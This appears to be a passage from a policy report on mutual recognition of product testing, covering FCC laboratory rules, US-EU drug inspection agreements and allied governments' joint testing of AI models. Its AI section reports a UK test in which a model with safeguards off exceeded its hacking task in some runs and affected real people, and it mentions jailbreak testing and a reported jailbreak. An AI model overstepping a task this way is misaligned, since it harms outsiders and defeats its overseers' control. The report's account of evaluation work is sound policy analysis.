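The FCC changed which laboratories may test devices. A phone must meet the same limits on power and interference whether it is tested in Texas or Shenzhen, and Chinese laboratories have followed American rules for years. The changes also don't affect 3GPP's international mobile standards, which Huawei's engineers still help to draft.

A common standard for laboratories also did not prevent the loss of recognition. American and Chinese laboratories both work to ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to be competent and impartial. The FCC kept the standard but decided in April to consider where a laboratory's employees work when it judges whether the laboratory is impartial. Governments can therefore agree on a standard for testers and still disagree about which testers meet it.

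This fits the prediction that distrust ends recognition of foreign tests before it ends common standards, though recognition lasted longer than the prediction might suggest. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019 but first withdrew recognition from laboratories more than six years later. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories kept testing most American electronics, probably because replacing them was expensive and mistakes did limited harm. A wrongly approved headset may interfere with a neighbour's radio, but wrongly approving an AI model that can break into computer networks could do far more damage, so governments may be quicker to reject foreign test results for AI.

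The model also left out reciprocity. It assumes that a country accepts foreign tests whenever the savings outweigh the risk. But one reason the FCC is ending an arrangement that saved American companies money is that China offered nothing in return. A government may likewise refuse to accept another country's AI evaluations unless that country accepts its own, even if it trusts that country's testers.

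Recognition of Chinese laboratories was also easy to end because it was never mutual. It depended only on the FCC's own rules, which the commissioners could change by a vote. Laboratories in the European Union, Britain and Japan are covered by agreements, and the FCC cited those commitments when it gave partner laboratories access to the faster review.

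## How did drug regulators come to accept one another's inspections, and has rivalry undone it?

Rivalry has not stopped drug regulators from accepting one another's inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union's medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, and they widened this arrangement in 2025 and 2026 despite Washington's threats of tariffs on imported medicines. The arrangement took almost two decades to start working, however, even though the two sides were allies throughout. Neither has a similar one with China, so the dispute between Washington and Beijing could not have ended one. But China shares a large set of written guidelines on medicines with the West, and it kept helping to write them after the trade war began.

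### Six sectors in one agreement

American and European negotiators concluded their mutual recognition agreement on 20 June 1997, according to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (1998), and the two sides formally adopted it in 1998. Companies had pushed hard for it. A group of American and European chief executives wanted one standard and one test that everyone would accept, and estimates of the savings ran to more than $1.5 billion.

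In the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (NIST, 1998), each side kept its own rules and agreed only to accept tests and inspections that the other side's bodies carried out against those rules. The treaty has six annexes, one for each sector. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) traces what happened to the annexes.

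| Annex | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Worked from June 2000 and lapsed in 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Never started |
| Medical devices | Defunct in 2003, after two extra years of preparation |
| Drug factory inspections | Never started in its original form |

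By 2016 only the first two were working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected to help.

Telecoms was the easiest sector because makers everywhere were already moving to international standards. It also needed the agreement less and less. In 1998 the EU began letting makers declare their own telecoms equipment compliant, so American exporters no longer needed a recognised laboratory. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that recognition is generally easiest to arrange for lightly regulated products, where a maker's own declaration would often be enough.

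The boats annex failed for a technical reason. It covered safety, and it no longer matched EU law once the EU added limits on noise and emissions. Few American exporters had wanted to use it anyway, because they had long-standing arrangements with European certifiers.

The electrical safety annex failed because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, did not trust the EU's choice of laboratories. EU member states sent OSHA applications for European laboratories, largely in languages other than English. OSHA rejected a number of them because they were incomplete or because of the language, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 began charging for the work. The annex had said that OSHA would rely on European authorities for those visits, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, thought that OSHA was breaking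 the agreement. Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system* reported that OSHA later rejected the whole European system, in which makers declare their own electrical products safe, and kept its requirement for independent testing.

In 2004 the two sides agreed to recognise each other's certificates for 49 types of marine equipment. This later addition went smoothly because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization and had nothing to reconcile. That year the Commission decided that agreements without such alignment were no longer worth negotiating.

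### Why allies left the drug annex unused

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that keeps batches of a medicine the same. It covers raw materials, written procedures, laboratory checks and what a factory does when something goes wrong. Inspectors visit factories to check that they follow the rules. Under the 1998 annex, the FDA would have accepted reports from European inspectors after a three-year transition, if it found their systems equivalent to its own.

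The annex printed the American and European definitions of GMP side by side instead of settling on one, with a promise to return to the subject. The FDA then found that it had to study each European country's laws, structures and habits as well as the EU's directives. It asked European officials to take part in joint training and joint inspections first, and complained that it had no extra money for this work. An FDA official quoted by Correia de Brito and colleagues said that the agency had refused to compromise its health mission for the balance of trade. By June 2002 the two sides had accepted that they disagreed.

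The European Commission may have had doubts too. Press reports at the time suggested that it was lukewarm because a close look would show inconsistencies between member states' inspectorates.

Differences in rules were a large part of the problem for medical devices, but they explain less about drug factories. Canada evaluated the same 15 European inspectorates within its own transition period, which was shorter than the American one. In 2000 American, European and Japanese regulators agreed a common guideline on good manufacturing practice for active ingredients, the part of a medicine that has the effect, but recognition took another 17 years. The FDA could learn from a shared standard what European inspectors should look for, but not how good they were at finding it.

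The FDA also had little reason to hurry. Trade officials had put drugs and medical devices into the package partly to balance the sectors that favoured the other side, but the FDA, an independent agency, had to do the work. If a European inspector missed a contaminated batch, Congress would blame the FDA. Consumer groups took the FDA's side. *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer organisations, repeated the coalition's view that such agreements should not cover sensitive areas of public health or be made between countries with unequal consumer protection.

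The FDA distrusted European inspectorates because it did not know how likely they were to pass a bad factory, and under the 1998 arrangement it would have had to pay to find out. Its distrust was not geopolitical, since nobody in Washington thought a European country would use drug inspections against the United States.

### What unlocked it

American law changed first. An inspection report describes how a company makes its product, and much of that is a trade secret. The FDA could not share these details with a foreign government without the company's written consent. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which became law on 9 July 2012, removed that requirement under certain conditions. The FDA must certify that the foreign government has the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets, and must get a written promise of confidentiality. The act also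 gave the FDA explicit power to recognise foreign inspections.

The FDA's own interests had also shifted. American medicines increasingly came from factories in India and China, which the FDA had to inspect with its existing staff. Meanwhile, it was still inspecting European plants with good records, sometimes in the same year as European inspectors did, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023). Each European inspection it could skip would free an inspector for a riskier site. By 2012, recognition would therefore save the FDA inspectors' time, whereas in 1998 the expected savings had been mainly for companies.

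In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits of member countries' inspectorates. This let the FDA learn about the inspectorates of 28 countries without designing a separate investigation of each.

The two sides then rewrote the annex, and the new version took effect on 1 November 2017. The amended United States–European Union annex, published by the US Trade Representative, made two modest but important changes of wording. The FDA would assess whether a European authority was "capable", and under the annex a capable authority did not need procedures identical to the FDA's. Accepting a document from the other side would mean relying on the facts in it, but each regulator could still draw its own conclusion from those facts and choose its own penalty.

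The new annex also had a deadline. The whole annex would end if the FDA had not assessed every EU country by 15 July 2019, provided the countries had sent in their paperwork on time. The 1998 version had also set a transition period, but little happened when it ran out.

### Inside a capability assessment

An assessment asks seven things about an inspectorate. It must have legal power to inspect against a GMP standard, manage conflicts of interest, judge risks, keep proper oversight of the factories in its territory, have enough resources and use them, employ trained inspectors, and be able to act when a medicine is bad. The work goes in stages:

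1. The EU audits the national inspectorate, using 78 indicators based on those of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a club of more than 50 regulators that includes the FDA. The FDA gets three months' notice and may observe. Part of the audit consists of watching the country's inspectors inspect a real factory.
2. The country sends the FDA a package. It contains the audit report, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who did those inspections, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, the procedures for finishing a report, and a list of the factories in the country.
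3. The FDA has the package translated into English and decides within 70 days of receiving the translation.
4. If the answer is no, the FDA must explain what is wrong in enough detail for the country to fix it, and the country can ask for another assessment.

OSHA had sent back applications in foreign languages, which helped cause the electrical annex to fail. The FDA addressed this problem by committing to have foreign-language documents translated.

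The EU had only one agency to assess, the FDA, and finished in June 2017. But the FDA had 28 to assess and two teams, each handling one country at a time. On the first day it recognised Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and Britain, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2017). EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists the dates for the others, which match the schedule in the annex at every stage. Germany followed on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July, four days before the deadline. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* notes that the job had taken five years, counting the audits from 2014.

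Maintaining recognition also requires the EU to audit each inspectorate every five or six years. The FDA may observe these audits, and may do its own if six years pass without one. Either side can suspend recognition of an authority, but it must give its reasons in writing and discuss what would resolve the problem.

Britain got its own agreement with the United States when it left the EU system at the start of 2021. Switzerland signed one in January 2023, and it took effect later that year.

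### The right to inspect anyway

Under Article 18 of the amended annex, each side kept the right to inspect factories in the other's territory, though this should be the exception. The inspecting authority must give notice, and the local authority may join the inspection. A regulator can also reject a report if the report contradicts itself or if other evidence suggests something is wrong with the medicine.

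These clauses probably made the agreement possible, even though they look like loopholes. In the earlier model, the audits gave the FDA an idea of p, the chance of a wrong pass. The right to inspect anyway limits L, the resulting loss, because a worried regulator can inspect before much harm is done. Keeping that right also makes an agency easier to defend to a legislature.

### What it has saved

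Mark Abdoo, then the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy, gave the first figures in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019). He reported that in the first two years the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European inspectors had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. Abdoo also mentioned a US National Academies report that had looked at such agreements worldwide and found surprisingly little data on whether they worked.

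The data are still hard to interpret because two FDA reports give very different totals. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, to Congress for the year to September 2025, counts 392 routine foreign inspections that FDA recognised, 368 listed under the EU and 24 under Britain. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, covering the same year, counts only 61 partner inspections in its surveillance of human medicines. The first total includes animal drugs and biological products, which may explain part of the gap but hardly all of it.

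The smaller figure could be a warning sign. The same series stood at a record 198 the year before, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA: 2024 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, so it fell by more than two-thirds in the first year of the new tariffs. But the FDA gives no reason for the fall, and it used 69 partner inspections to help decide on pending drug applications, more than in any earlier year. If American officials had stopped trusting European inspectors, they would have been very unlikely to rely on them more when reviewing new medicines.

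Companies also save money. Since 11 July 2019, a firm importing human medicines from the United States has not had to test each batch again in the EU, as long as the American maker has tested it there and supplies a certificate. That part of the annex could start only once the FDA had recognised every EU country, so importers in Germany could not benefit until it had recognised Slovakia's inspectorate.

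### Common guidelines and China's entry

Regulators write the common rules through a separate body, now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990. It publishes guidelines on matters such as how long to store a medicine to show that it remains stable, how to run a clinical trial, and how to report side effects. Its best-known product is a common format for applications to approve a medicine, which lets a company prepare most of an application once for use in several countries.

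A working group of experts drafts each guideline and seeks consensus. The draft then goes out for public comment in each region, the group revises it, and the ICH's regulators adopt the final text. Each regulator then puts it into effect at home. The ICH does not inspect factories or approve medicines, and following the same guideline does not oblige one regulator to accept another's decision.

The ICH opened up to other countries after it became a Swiss association in 2015, and China's drug regulator joined in June 2017. Regulators that join must put a few basic guidelines into effect early, including those on clinical trials, drug stability and making active ingredients. In January 2018 China announced that it would apply five more, on the common file format, medical terminology and reporting side effects. It rewrote its clinical trial rules in 2020 to bring them closer to the ICH's, and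 China says it has since put nearly all the guidelines into effect.

China's role in international drug regulation grew during the trade war. In June 2018, a month before the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods, ICH members elected China's regulator, now called the National Medical Products Administration, to the management committee. They re-elected it in 2021 and 2024, and its experts sit in the working groups with the FDA's. In 2023 China also applied to join PIC/S, whose indicators the EU and the FDA use to judge inspectorates.

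This resembles what happened with memory chips and mobile networks. Like those standards, the guidelines are public, and companies on both sides want them. To sell in the United States, Chinese firms need files that the FDA can read, and American and European firms now license many of their experimental drugs from China.

### The security turn

In April 2025 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into imported medicines under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In September President Trump announced a 100% tariff on branded and patented medicines from 1 October, with an exception for companies building factories in the United States. The administration then delayed the start while it negotiated with drug companies. A joint US-EU statement in August had already capped the rate for the EU at 15%.

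The investigation arose from concern about dependence on foreign factories, and the FDA's figures support that concern for China and India. Between 2020 and 2025, China's share of the sites that make active ingredients for American companies' approved medicines rose from 12.2% to 14.7%, and India's rose from 17.9% to 21.2%.

Other measures were aimed at China in particular:

- **The BIOSECURE Act.** Congress passed it in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from contracting with firms that use them for the work. An earlier version had named Chinese companies such as the gene-sequencing group BGI and the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The final one gave the White House budget office a year to draw up a list. It does not stop the FDA from approving a medicine that a listed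 company helped to make.
- **Cells and genetic data.** A Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' genetic and health data to China since April 2025, with an exemption for data that companies need in order to get medicines approved. In June the FDA said that it would halt new trials in which companies send patients' living cells to China or other hostile countries for genetic engineering and then put them back into the patients.
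- **Trial data.** Press reports in September 2025 described a draft executive order that would subject Chinese trial data to tougher review at the FDA and put deals to license Chinese drugs through a national security check.

The exemption in the data rule resembles the one the Commerce Department wrote for standards meetings after it listed Huawei. The FDA's announcement on cells shows that such an exemption can shrink, since the agency was stopping a practice that it complained the data rule had allowed.

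Scientific doubts about Chinese trial data are older than the security concerns and separate from them. In February 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a lung cancer drug tested only in China, needed more trials before approval. The FDA objected that the patients did not resemble American ones and that the trial had compared the drug with a treatment American doctors no longer considered the best. A 1998 ICH guideline on using foreign trial data allows regulators to ask such questions. A blanket rule against data from China would instead mean judging trials by their location, as the FCC now judges telecoms laboratories.

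China's response has been narrower. In March 2025 it banned the American company Illumina from selling gene sequencers there, then lifted the ban that November as part of the truce between the two presidents. It had restricted foreign access to Chinese patients' genetic material since 2019, well before Washington took similar steps. None of this affected the ICH, and China still lets American inspectors in. The FDA inspected 218 drug and device factories there in the year to September 2025, nearly as many as in the whole EU, even though that year included the worst months of the tariff war.

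### How far the shield reaches

Recognition between the United States and the EU grew during the same months. According to EMA, European regulators could rely on FDA inspections in other countries from 1 October 2025, the day the American tariff on medicines was due to start. A European authority may now postpone its own visit to a factory in, say, India or China after reading the FDA's report. The FDA began using European inspections in the same way. On 29 May 2026 the FDA finished assessing the EU's inspectorates for animal medicines, and European importers stopped retesting batches of those medicines too. An FDA representative attended every meeting of the EU inspectors' working group in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026).

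Under the amended annex, the two sides were supposed to consider by July 2022 whether to add human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, but neither was covered as of June 2026. Delays are normal in this field. The work on animal medicines also ran years late, and most of that delay came before the tariffs.

The case is a fairly good test of whether treating a product as a security matter leads governments to treat its testing as one too. Washington used Section 232, a security law, against allies' medicines, yet inspectors on both sides carried on. In the model, this may be because a tariff shrinks the market open to both sides but does not make the other side's inspectors any more likely to miss a bad factory. With the model's starting values and only 70% of the market open, accepting foreign results still brings a small gain, 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.4. The American complaint about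 European medicines was that too many were imported, and nobody in the dispute claimed that German inspectors were careless.

The inspection agencies also had their own reasons to protect the arrangement, because it saves each of them from staffing some inspections itself. Ending it would mean moving inspectors from riskier factories back to European ones. The FCC had no such stake in Chinese laboratories, because the savings went to electronics companies.

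Where China was concerned, drug safety was much less shielded from rivalry in matters of trust than in guidelines. The FDA has better evidence on Chinese drug factories than the FCC published on Chinese laboratories. Of the 163 inspections in China that the quality report classifies for the year to September 2025, 8% ended in the worst category, compared with 18% worldwide and 21.6% in the United States. The comparison is rough because the FDA picks factories by risk, not at random, and has usually warned foreign factories in advance, though it said in May 2025 that it would do so less often. Still, the figures don't support the idea that Chinese factories do worse than others when American inspectors visit.

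That has not brought recognition of China's inspectorate any closer. Good factories would not be enough, because a capability assessment looks at the inspectors, their independence and how their government handles secrets. The 2012 law would require the FDA to certify that Beijing has shown it can protect American companies' trade secrets. After the Justice Department's warning to the FCC about stolen trade secrets, an FDA commissioner seems unlikely to sign that certificate, however well China's inspectors did on the 78 indicators.

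## How far have allied governments got with testing AI models together?

Allied governments largely agree on how to test AI models, and they have run three joint tests since 2024, mostly using models that anyone can download. To test the most capable new models before release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation, and in 2026 the US government intervened more than once over when foreigners, including British government testers, could get access to them. None of the arrangements described here requires one government to accept another's evaluation in place of its own.

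### The Network

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). China is not a member. The members founded the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, and Britain coordinates it in 2026. It has no laboratories of its own and can't make a developer hand over a model.

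When members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it in late 2025, they dropped the word "safety" and refocused on the science of evaluation. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from their own institutes' names that year. The change may have made it easier for Washington to stay, because an administration that opposes binding safety rules can still want accurate measurements. Methods of measurement have also been easier to agree on than policy in the chip industry.

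### Three joint tests

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, San Francisco, November 2024 | One model on academic knowledge, invented facts and ability in several languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Multilingual test, Paris, February 2025 | Two models on whether their safeguards hold in ten languages | Every member except the United States |
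| Agent test, Vancouver, July 2025 | Several models on leaking information, fraud and hacking | Every member except the United States |

The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. The institutes chose familiar kinds of test because they mainly wanted to see whether they would get the same results. They learned that small differences in set-up could change a score. For example, companies that host a model often round its numbers to save memory, so two institutes using the same model through different hosts may get slightly different answers. Results also depend on the wording of the question and how much randomness the model's settings allow.

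Singapore, Japan and Britain led the multilingual test, which checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and France's Mistral Large, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. These covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The languages ranged from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili.

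Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, but part of the difference came from the testing. A literal translation can make a harmful request harmless or nonsensical. A prompt about defrauding the American tax agency needs a local equivalent in Kenya. To decide whether each answer was acceptable, the institutes used another language model as a judge and checked it against human reviewers. The judge's reliability varied. A model that refuses a request and then gives half the instructions is hard to classify, even for two people who share a language. The institutes concluded that they needed clearer instructions for reviewers and more careful testing of the automatic judge.

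The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on information leaks and fraud, and Britain the work on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. This time the institutes tested both open-weight models and models that only their developers can run, using tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on how to run such tests than on how well each model did, because small changes in test design can greatly affect the results.

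The number of attempts an institute allows can greatly change its test results. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a simulated computer each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works will record about 89%, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Both figures are valid, but the first applies to a hacker who gets one chance before the defenders notice, and the second to one who can try ten times.

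Chance also affects results when tests are short. If an agent solves 20 of 40 separate tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be from about 35% to 65%. Two institutes that report 45% and 58% may therefore be measuring the same ability. Unless both report their uncertainty, officials might mistake a random gap for a disagreement between the institutes.

These exercises required less trust than joint testing can. The public tasks revealed no secrets, and any institute could download the models in the first two exercises without permission from a company or a foreign government. The American and British institutes did more sensitive joint work outside the Network in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The absence of the United States from the two later exercises is also worrying, since most of the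 leading developers are American. The change of administration in January 2025 may explain it.

### Agreement on method

Members of the Network met again in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of consensus the following February. According to AISI, they agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it. To find out the worst a model could do, evaluators should try to bring out its best performance, and to predict everyday behaviour, they should imitate everyday use. They should check the quality of their results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should also estimate uncertainty, make test conditions realistic, and consider how a model performs across languages and cultures.

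The remaining points are about reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's capabilities, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

None of the eight points sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. This fits the earlier prediction that the members would agree on methods more easily than on thresholds. The points are also general enough that few competent evaluators would object to them, so agreeing on them is only modest evidence that the members could agree on something harder.

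The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed. By July 2026 three of the institutes had published papers on them.

| Open question in February 2026 | Follow-up by July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators do first when money, time and staff are short? | Paper from France |
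| Which methods and results should evaluators share, and which should they keep secret? | Paper from Canada |
| How flexible should templates for evaluation reports be? | None listed |
| How should evaluators test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it? | Paper from Singapore |

The French institute recommends that evaluators first work out what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with quick tests and test further only where those tests find something. Singapore's paper discusses how to build realistic test environments for whole systems, and how to judge the steps an AI system takes as well as the outcome.

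Canada's paper matters most for cooperation between governments. It argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help attackers, and developers might train their models on the questions. But nobody can fully repeat a test whose questions are secret, so the point on reproducibility is hardest to follow in the tests governments care about most. Allies would have to exchange the questions privately or trust each other's results.

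The Network completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it is for third-party evaluators, meaning those outside the company that built the model. The guide covers how to define an evaluation's objective, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and run and record the tests. It includes the settings used to generate answers and the rules for scoring them, both of which caused problems in the joint tests. The members plan to add more guidance, particularly on agents.

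The guide builds on a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the American testing centre. The guide is a shared measurement method in the sense used earlier in this report. It has some features of a technical standard, but evaluators are not required to follow it.

### The June export order

While the Network was finishing its guide, the US government restricted access to two new Anthropic models with similar underlying technology. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

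The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign-born employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The order was the first American export control to target specific AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have controlled some models as a category.

The government cited national security. Anthropic believed that officials had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). If so, the order was poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Anthropic's decision to switch off the models, not the order itself, kept them from both.

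Washington relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign access returned later in the summer. But the government did not hand these decisions back to the companies. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

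AISI did get to test Mythos 5, though it is unclear whether this was before, during or after the ban. On 4 August it reported that the test had gone wrong. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had a live internet connection and its hacking safeguards were switched off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI normally allowed internet access in hacking tests at the time but has since stopped doing so.

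### The September request

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had never before left the British institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. The decision prompted fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

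The British government responded mildly in public. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with industry, including Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). In the week Mythos was released, AISI tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability, so the United States had not cut Britain off from every powerful new model.

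On 24 September, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the request the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

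A senior American official gave two reasons. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official also told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that it applied the same policy to every new frontier model, meaning the most advanced ones.

The security reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, and a government would rather repair its own networks before more people have the model. Testers often work with the safeguards switched off, so each extra institute gives someone another place to steal or misuse an unprotected version. AISI's accident in August showed that this risk is real, although the official did not cite the accident. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models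 From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the request to the administration's wider worries about cybersecurity.

But these arguments better support a short delay and careful handling than treating British government testers like other foreigners. Britain and the United States already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and British networks need repairing too. The ownership reason is different because it would apply even to a model that posed no security risk. It also implies that the developer's government gets access first, however competent the testers are.

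Anthropic seems to have complied, although the White House had only made a request. The company had good reason to comply, since the government had shown in June that it could shut down Anthropic's newest products within hours. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States lacked this kind of power over its internet companies. Export-control law gives it that power over AI developers, and in June the government used it as a chokepoint.

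### The reversal and what followed

The White House changed its mind within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph's story is the main evidence, since representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The reversal fitted a wider change in Washington, where Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

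AISI's publications since then suggest that access resumed, at least with OpenAI. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and an error in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had already worked with GPT-6 Astra in September, so its test of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of continued access. But the report doesn't show that AISI received that model before its release, or that Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1.

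Cooperation with Anthropic had not broken down either. On 23 October, less than two months after Mythos 5.1 bypassed AISI, Anthropic and AISI coordinated their publications on the August accident, an embarrassing failure. Anthropic published its own analysis at the same time as AISI released an independent investigation.

### Access and methods

The dispute gave Britain no reason to distrust American test methods, and nobody in Washington complained publicly about British ones. The Network published its guide in July, between the export order and the September request, and based it partly on an American document. Any evaluator can use the guide without permission, just as Chinese engineers can still use JEDEC's memory standards.

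We should not read too much into the methods' survival. The disruption lasted only a few months, and the United States had already stayed out of two joint tests, so it had less cooperation left to withdraw. A written method is also of limited use to an institute without a model to test. In September, British evaluators had the guide but no first-hand knowledge of Mythos 5.1.

In telecoms, the FCC can reject a foreign laboratory's results, but it can't stop anyone from buying a phone and testing it. An AI developer can keep a model on its own computers, so the exporting country can prevent foreign tests entirely. The AI dispute was about whether the exporting country would let an ally's laboratory start testing, rather than whether the importing country trusted the exporter's laboratories, as in the telecoms dispute.

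Refusing an ally access to models also makes it rely more on the other side's test results. The model of recognition earlier in this report assumed that a country could always run its own tests. Suppose again that a wrongly passed product causes a loss of 50. If American testers wrongly pass 4 unsafe models in 100 releases, Britain's expected loss from relying on them is 0.04 × 50 = 2 per release. If nobody tests and 20 releases in 100 are unsafe, the expected loss is 10. Without access, Britain would do better to rely on the American tests, even though it would rather run its own. These numbers are invented, but they show how refusal could push an ally into accepting foreign tests without any agreement about their quality. Britain has little bargaining power to prevent this, because companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily.

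At the UN General Assembly in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to push for agreement. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Burnham stressed that Britain was America's closest ally, and that relationship may be why his government responded so quietly to the loss of Mythos 5.1.

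### Britain and Canada

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the governments will develop compatible standards and identify where common international ones are most needed. They will also share more information, using Five Eyes channels for the most sensitive reports. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on the abilities of new models, emerging risks and evaluation methods.

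In the announcement, the two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They want their standards to enable "recognition" of good security practices, but neither country commits to accepting the other's evaluation of a model. Joint evaluations may still matter, because staff who have worked in each other's institutes would know how carefully the other side tests. The FDA came to trust European drug inspectors partly by observing audits of their work.

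The partnership between Britain and Canada can't solve the access problem. The most capable public models come from American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, is not among the leaders. The two governments can pool their methods and staff, and perhaps negotiate together with developers, but neither can order the release of a model that the US government wants to hold back.

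### The Paris Declaration

A wider group signed a declaration on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

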